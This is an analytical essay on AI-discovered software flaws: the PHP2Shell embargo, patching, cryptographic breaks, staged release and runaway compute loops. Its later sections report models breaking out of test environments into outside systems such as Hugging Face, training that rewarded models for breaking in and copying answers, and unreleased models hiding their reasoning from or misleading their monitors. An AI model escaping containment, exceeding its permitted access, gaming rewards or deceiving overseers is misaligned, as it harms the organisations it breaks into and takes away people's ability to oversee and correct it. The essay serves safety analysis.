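Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The fix was released 71 days after the flaw was reported, and writing the patch took nearly all of that time. Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the fix touched 390 files because code throughout PHP relied on the old behaviour. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but the Foundation says a person works on every patch.

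During those ten weeks the maintainers relied on an embargo, an agreement that everyone who knows about a flaw will keep it secret until a set time so that suppliers can prepare repairs. Close to 100 suppliers were working under this embargo, but it failed in several ways. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Another security company publicly confirmed the rumours. Chainguard then released its fixed builds more than six hours early, which gave attackers a repaired version to study while most PHP users were still waiting for a fix.

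Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports of working attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes this, citing a PHP Foundation board member who says that people had only been probing. Barnes argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. Lorenc's other reason is harder to rebut. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that night the company found the flaw by asking a frontier model to look for serious vulnerabilities. The hint made the search much easier, but others could get a similar hint from rumours, and ten weeks is a long time to keep a flaw secret if a competent firm can rediscover it overnight.

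### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers first exploited the flaws somewhere between four days before the patches and three days after, depending on what counts as exploitation. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon that dates the first attempt to four days before the patches, but Amazon could not tell whether such attempts would have worked on real systems. The PHP team knew of no working exploit when it released the patches. The first confirmed success, against another decoy server, appears in a report dated 24 October.

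Defenders' patching times varied far more. The hosting company DreamHost had patched its whole network by about the next day. CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release. Many smaller operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and whether it had installed properly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

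Some owners took their sites offline to gain time for repairs. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that certain Wikipedia services went offline until staff could patch them, and Greig reports that hundreds of sites were taken down. 4chan stopped accepting posts. The Internet Archive also went offline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes its founder, Brewster Kahle, as saying that within about a day, staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, tested the fixes by running simulated attacks with local models, and put the site back online. PHP's maintainers had issued no patches for versions that old.

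The damage was smaller than many people feared. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release, but most of it seems to have achieved little. Other researchers' findings fit SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Dream counted 25 servers fully taken over in the largest known campaign, which was apparently Chinese and helped by AI. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives the count as 24 firewalls in four countries.

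Fast patching helped, but so did luck. According to one explanation that Tsai relays, the attack needs successive requests to reach the same part of a server, and other visitors' requests interfere with this on a busy site. An equally widespread flaw that worked reliably on the first attempt would have been much worse.

### Computers that nobody patches

Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions its maintainers no longer support.

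A simple model shows why those machines matter so much. Suppose that a share u of the vulnerable machines never gets the patch, and that half of the remaining machines install it in every h days. After t days the exposed share is

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h)

Adding this up day by day gives the average time that a machine stays exposed:

| Never patched (u) | Half of the rest patch every | Average exposure in the first week | In the first year |
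|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 days | 6.3 days | 190 days |
| 50% | 1 day | 4.2 days | 183 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 5.7 days | 49 days |
| 10% | 1 day | 2.0 days | 38 days |

If half the machines never get the patch, installing it ten times as fast on the others cuts exposure by a third in the first week but by only 3% over the year. Yang hopes that AI running alongside a website will one day install patches automatically. That would help careful owners in an emergency but do little for forgotten servers, because nobody would switch the AI on.

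Criminals already exploit unpatched machines. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, in which AI agents carried out break-ins while a person approved each step. One of the flaws it exploited has a catalogue number from 2024, so owners had had well over a year to repair it. Password reuse helped the attackers most. In one case a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security tools, which no patch would have prevented.

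Maintainers are short of people as well as time. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it. Between July and late October they published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each confirmed flaw. Cheaper AI searches will bring more of both kinds of report. Maintainers can also become targets. Lake recounts that during a British government test in July, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainers to accept it, but they refused.

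### When several teams find the same flaw

The PHP case somewhat supports the gradualist view that easy flaws run out. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, and OpenAI says Wiz found both flaws independently.

Biologists use overlaps of this kind to count fish. They catch and mark n₁ fish, return them to the lake, catch n₂ more, and see how many of those, m, already carry a mark. The lake then holds roughly

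N = n₁ × n₂ / m

When searchers keep finding the same flaws in a program, few are left that they could find. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 40 are the same, together they have found 60 of an estimated total of about 63. If only 10 are the same, they have found 90 of an estimated 250.

PHP gives weaker evidence than this suggests. The formula assumes the searches are independent, but Calif was using OpenAI's model, and copies of one model miss some of the same flaws. We also hear about the overlap on a famous flaw but not about the hundreds of minor ones that only one team found. Finally, the estimate covers only flaws that present models can find. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, yet it says the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz made the full danger clear.

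A third related flaw emerged within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that it requires "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and that the maintainers left it for a routine release. One example proves little, but this is what we would expect if the easier flaws are found first.

If four friendly teams can find the same flaw, a hostile team can too, and it can act without anyone's agreement. Flaws may run out in the long term but become more dangerous in the weeks between their discovery and the installation of a fix. OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan as drawing on the PHP case and leaving maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first. The plan may make embargoes more orderly, but it can't stop an outsider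 from running the same search.

### Cryptography takes years

People running PHP could install a patch in an afternoon. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes far longer, because everyone who uses it to exchange data has to switch, and many devices have the old algorithm built into their hardware.

HAWK was an easy case for defenders because nobody had deployed it, so its designers could withdraw it. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it, and it was meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Key strength is measured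 in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say they found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

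Both companies now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Most organisations will take longer. The US standards agency, NIST, invited proposals for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, an algorithm for making digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than it should be, and NIST has set a final deadline of the end of 2030 for abandoning it.

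The cryptographer Michele Mosca offers a rule for deciding when to start replacing an encryption algorithm. If data must stay secret for x years and the switch takes y years, the data is at risk when somebody can break the old algorithm less than x + y years from now. Medical records that need ten years of secrecy, held by a hospital that needs five years to switch, are safe only if the attack is at least fifteen years away. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once the attack exists, so switching later doesn't protect messages already recorded.

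Withholding the methods gives everyone some time. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. Nobody has measured the gap for breaking codes, but if it is the same, anyone could download a model of this ability by about the middle of 2027, or somewhat later because the companies have not released their models. Defenders also worry about signatures because computers check them before installing an update, so an attacker who could forge one might distribute malicious software as a patch.

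### Sudden finds and smooth trends

If an algorithm survives two years of expert review and is then broken in 60 hours, that does not necessarily mean AI ability has jumped. A weaker model might have found the same attack in 600 hours, or come close and failed, and nobody would have announced either result.

The most dangerous flaws would turn up irregularly even if AI's hacking ability rose smoothly. Suppose that AI finds 1,000 serious flaws in one quarter and 20% more in each quarter after that, and that one in 5,000 threatens the whole internet. The expected number of such emergencies is 0.2 in the first quarter, 0.24 in the second and 0.29 in the third. Most quarters would pass without an emergency, and the average would not show which quarter would bring one. A smooth trend in time horizons can therefore measure ability accurately without letting defenders predict when the next emergency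 will come.

The evidence for a jump would be stronger if a new model solved many problems in a set where its predecessor had solved none and had not come close. The December announcement is weak evidence against a jump. Two companies found weaknesses of this kind at about the same time, which suggests that general progress had brought several models close to being able to find them. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses, or how close their previous models had come.

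### What defenders gain over time

If nobody changed a program, repairs would eventually remove all its flaws, but most programs keep changing. Suppose programmers add 20 new flaws a month and defenders remove 10% of those present each month. The total settles at 200, the number added divided by the fraction removed. If AI led programmers to add code eight times as fast, as at Anthropic, with as many flaws per line, they would add 160 flaws a month and the total would settle at 1,600. But if AI testing caught 90% of the new flaws before release, only 16 a month would get through, and the total would settle at 160, below the original 200. The outcome depends more on whether makers test software before release than on how much code AI writes.

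Mathematical proof could do better still. In formal verification, people state a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and write a proof that a computer can check line by line. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Writing such proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a project with Theorem, Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found in the process.

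A general proof of this kind for PHP would have ruled out memory corruption, including both of October's flaws. Present proofs are more limited. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. PHP is much larger and has to work with other people's extensions. A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state, so a proof about memory would not have helped the victim who used one password for everything. And it protects only owners who install the proved version.

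### Damage and loop gain

Most defence limits damage without changing the gain of the compute loop, in which captured computers help an AI capture more. That gain depends on m, the percentage by which captured compute rises when hacking ability rises by 1%. If repairs halve the number of machines open to attack at every level of ability, the attacker captures half as much compute, but a 1% rise in ability still increases captured compute by m percent.

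Halving the number of targets slightly lowers the gain for an attacker who also has computers they didn't steal. Someone with 100 chips who would have captured 900 captures 450 instead, so stolen chips make up 82% of the total rather than 90%, and the gain falls by about 9%.

Defence lowers m if it improves along with attack. Suppose a model that is 1% better at finding flaws lets an attacker capture 3% more computers, but lets defenders using the same model close off 2% of the targets. Then m would be about 1. If 1% more compute raised hacking ability by 0.38%, half the value measured for GPT-5.3 Codex, the gain would fall from 1.14, which is enough for a runaway, to 0.38. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on defenders having models about as good as the attacker's and getting the repairs installed. If an attacker trained a better model in secret, defenders would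 have made their repairs with a weaker one.

Defenders can also stop copies of an AI from spreading by pushing R, the average number of successors each copy leaves, below 1. Repairs that halved the chance of each break-in would bring an R of 1.5 down to 0.75. Quicker detection would lower R too, but by how much against the best models is uncertain, because AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them.

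Even a disaster on the scale people feared in October might have added little to the compute loop, because few web servers contain chips suited to AI. An attacker could have stolen data from millions of sites and gained hardly any capacity to train a model.

Better patching does not slow the skill loop, in which a model practises in its developer's own laboratory, or the research loop, which runs on chips developers already control. It may even speed up the skill loop slightly, since developers turn records of repaired flaws into practice tasks.

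## Whether slower release and containment would stop a runaway

If developers released powerful models slowly, defenders could fix more software flaws before attackers exploited them. A model on its developer's computers can't collect money or copy itself onto hacked machines until the developer releases it, a thief takes the weights, or the model escapes. Until then, the developer can give access first to people who maintain important software, widen access in stages, and stop if something goes wrong.

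This is a good argument about the compute loop, which needs captured computers, though it assumes that containment works. It is much weaker for the skill and research loops, which can both run inside the laboratory for months before any release. For example, a model could already have helped to train its successor before the company began a staged release.

Holding a model back slows these loops a little because the company can't sell access to it and spend the revenue on chips, though investors might pay for the chips anyway.

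### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It added about 150 more organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved to three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. OpenAI has a similar programme for trusted defenders, and encouraged more of them to join after the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

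Anthropic reported in an update on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, with these results:

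| Serious open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without a full check) | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic points out that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and that it may have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes 97 known patches for 1,596 reports across all severity levels.

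Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds "something fishy" about the data and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's result suggests that it is, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The complaint about withheld details is stronger, because Anthropic claimed 421 fixes after five months and the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile the published records with that number.

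Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that the US government also blocked the launch of Mythos for a while, and later the launch of GPT-5.6. He thinks faster release would have done more good than harm, since defenders had so far gained more from AI than attackers had. But attackers may have gained less partly because they couldn't get the new models.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan would eventually find nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers made 421 known fixes in five months, or about 84 a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to repair the serious flaws, even if every fix so far had been for one of them. The count probably misses some fixes, and the pace may rise. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months.

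Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady pace during a head start of H months, and each repair takes T months. When the head start ends, they have repaired a share

(H − T) / H

of what they found, because they are still working on everything from the last T months.

| Time to repair each flaw (T) | Repaired after a 4-month head start | After a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 88% | 93% |
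| 3 months | 25% | 57% |
| 6 months | none | 14% |

Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but this average was taken so early that it leaves out the slow cases. The PHP patches took more than two months. Checking each report and getting owners to install the patch add more time. A head start of a few months may be enough for a company repairing its own product, but more staff would help volunteers whose code runs on millions of neglected machines more than a longer head start would.

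Restricting the newest model also leaves the previous generation available to everyone. The research organisation RAND had earlier given people eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of security puzzles. Both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a coding agent, running publicly available models from the spring of 2026. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of security.

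Part of the difference comes from the tools, since people in the first study had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while the agent could act on its own. Nobody was defending the puzzles, and RAND did not measure how much AI helps defenders. Still, many more people could now attack an unpatched system. More attackers cause more damage but don't raise the loop gain, because a novice who breaks into a company with a rented model doesn't improve the model.

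### Removing hacking from the training data

Staged access isn't possible with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them. The Chinese company Moonshot tried another precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it scheduled for release by 4 November 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

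| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, with programming prominent among them. Learning to understand and repair code teaches a model most of what it needs to exploit code, so a developer can't remove one skill without affecting the other.

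The precaution is also easy to undo. Someone who has the weights can train the model on the missing material, and the Princeton experiment improved a hacking agent for less than $36. Saxe expects national militaries to eventually retrain open-weight models for their own operations. An attacker who doesn't want to retrain a model can use DeepSeek's, which scored higher. Filtering the data therefore delays some misuse by people with little skill but does almost nothing to stop a well-funded group from starting its own skill loop.

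### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In each case the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that apply to released models.

| Developer | How the models reached the internet | Outside systems they entered | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a closed test environment | Hugging Face and accounts on several other services | The security teams at Hugging Face and OpenAI each spotted unusual activity |
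| Anthropic | A testing partner's set-up had left a connection open by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 earlier test runs |
| Meta | The same partner, Irregular, had made the same kind of mistake | One company, which Meta did not name | Meta has not explained |

OpenAI's case was the most serious, because its models found their own way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. About two months before the disclosure, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then took at least a week from the first bad behaviour in the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own models were responsible.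 By then Hugging Face had called the FBI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a less dramatic failure that took longer to find. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The two victims it had reached hadn't noticed anything. The models had been told they had no internet access, and mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

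Meta gave the least information. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not broken out of its test environment or done anything sophisticated. AISI had its own incident in July, during a test in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unauthorised actions across 122 attempts, none of which is known to have caused harm.

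OpenAI and Anthropic then tightened their controls. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, restricted its test systems, which slowed its research somewhat, and delayed the release of Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its hacking tests and some of its riskier training. The company also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Before they begin, outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed, and they must tell the model explicitly what it may not touch. Meta said it was investigating.

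Saxe thinks known precautions, such as better isolation and people watching the models, would have prevented all these incidents. He expects containment to get harder because developers want to train models on realistic tasks, which require some access to the outside world, and have to run tens of thousands of copies at once.

### What the break-ins say about a runaway

The incidents show that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, which rules out the simplest version of the deployment argument. They also suggest that an escaped model might go unnoticed for a week or more at OpenAI and about three months at Anthropic, which would give it time for many attempts to copy itself.

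Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody has reported that any of these models used the machines they entered to train or run more models. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, said in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) that the incidents are "cause for concern, but not in a science fiction-y way", because the models were doing what people had told them to do. The incidents show that models can take the first steps of the compute loop, escaping containment and entering other machines, but they provide no evidence about the later steps.

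OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour, which comes closer to a feedback loop. When the tools for a task were missing or broken, models learned to look for weaknesses in their environment. One earned a full reward after breaking into the program it was meant to recreate and copying the answer. In such a case, a successful break-in changes the model's weights and makes the next one more likely. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 exercises that could be solved by cheating. In simulations that involved no real systems, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly.

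Training of this kind makes a model more willing to break in, but not necessarily better at it. OpenAI's report gives no sign that each round of cheating improved the models' skill more than the previous one did. But Wei Dai's argument depends on attackers holding back when their odds are poor, and this training makes that less likely.

Break-ins can also build on one another without any improvement in the model. During OpenAI's incident, a second model used access that earlier agents had left behind. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by continuing from where a different one had stopped. These gains end when the owner cleans up the system, so they are more a reason to clean up thoroughly than a sign of a runaway.

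### Models that never leave the laboratory

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

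The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, but the companies did not contradict the sources in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

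Anthropic is right about this, and the point is even stronger for a runaway than the spokesperson suggested. Restricting the best models to internal use would keep them away from criminals, but also from most defenders. The models would still help their developers with AI research, and the only loss to that research would be some revenue.

Delays inside the laboratory would have more effect. Suppose a developer takes 8 weeks to build an improved model, and each model helps build the next one in 10% less time. Now add a 4-week safety review, during which nobody may use the new model for research.

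| Improved models built | Weeks needed without reviews | Weeks needed with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 53 |
| 10 | 52 | 92 |
| 20 | 70 | 150 |
| 40 | 79 | 239 |

Without reviews, the time between models shrinks towards zero, and the developer would in theory build an unlimited number of them before week 80. Reviews keep new models at least 4 weeks apart, which limits how fast the loop can run and gives people a regular chance to stop it. But a fixed review doesn't bring the loop gain below 1, because growth could still accelerate if each model improved on its predecessor by a larger percentage than the one before.

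A company would hesitate to do this alone because, in the same table, a competitor that skipped the reviews would have its twentieth model before the careful company had its eighth. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way to slow the whole industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Saxe would welcome a pause if every American and Chinese laboratory joined it, but doesn't expect them to. The testing scheme that the US government discussed with developers in August was voluntary and, Reuters reported, would not cover open-weight models. An agreement about internal use would also be harder to check than one about release, because the public can see when a company releases a model but not when its researchers start using one.
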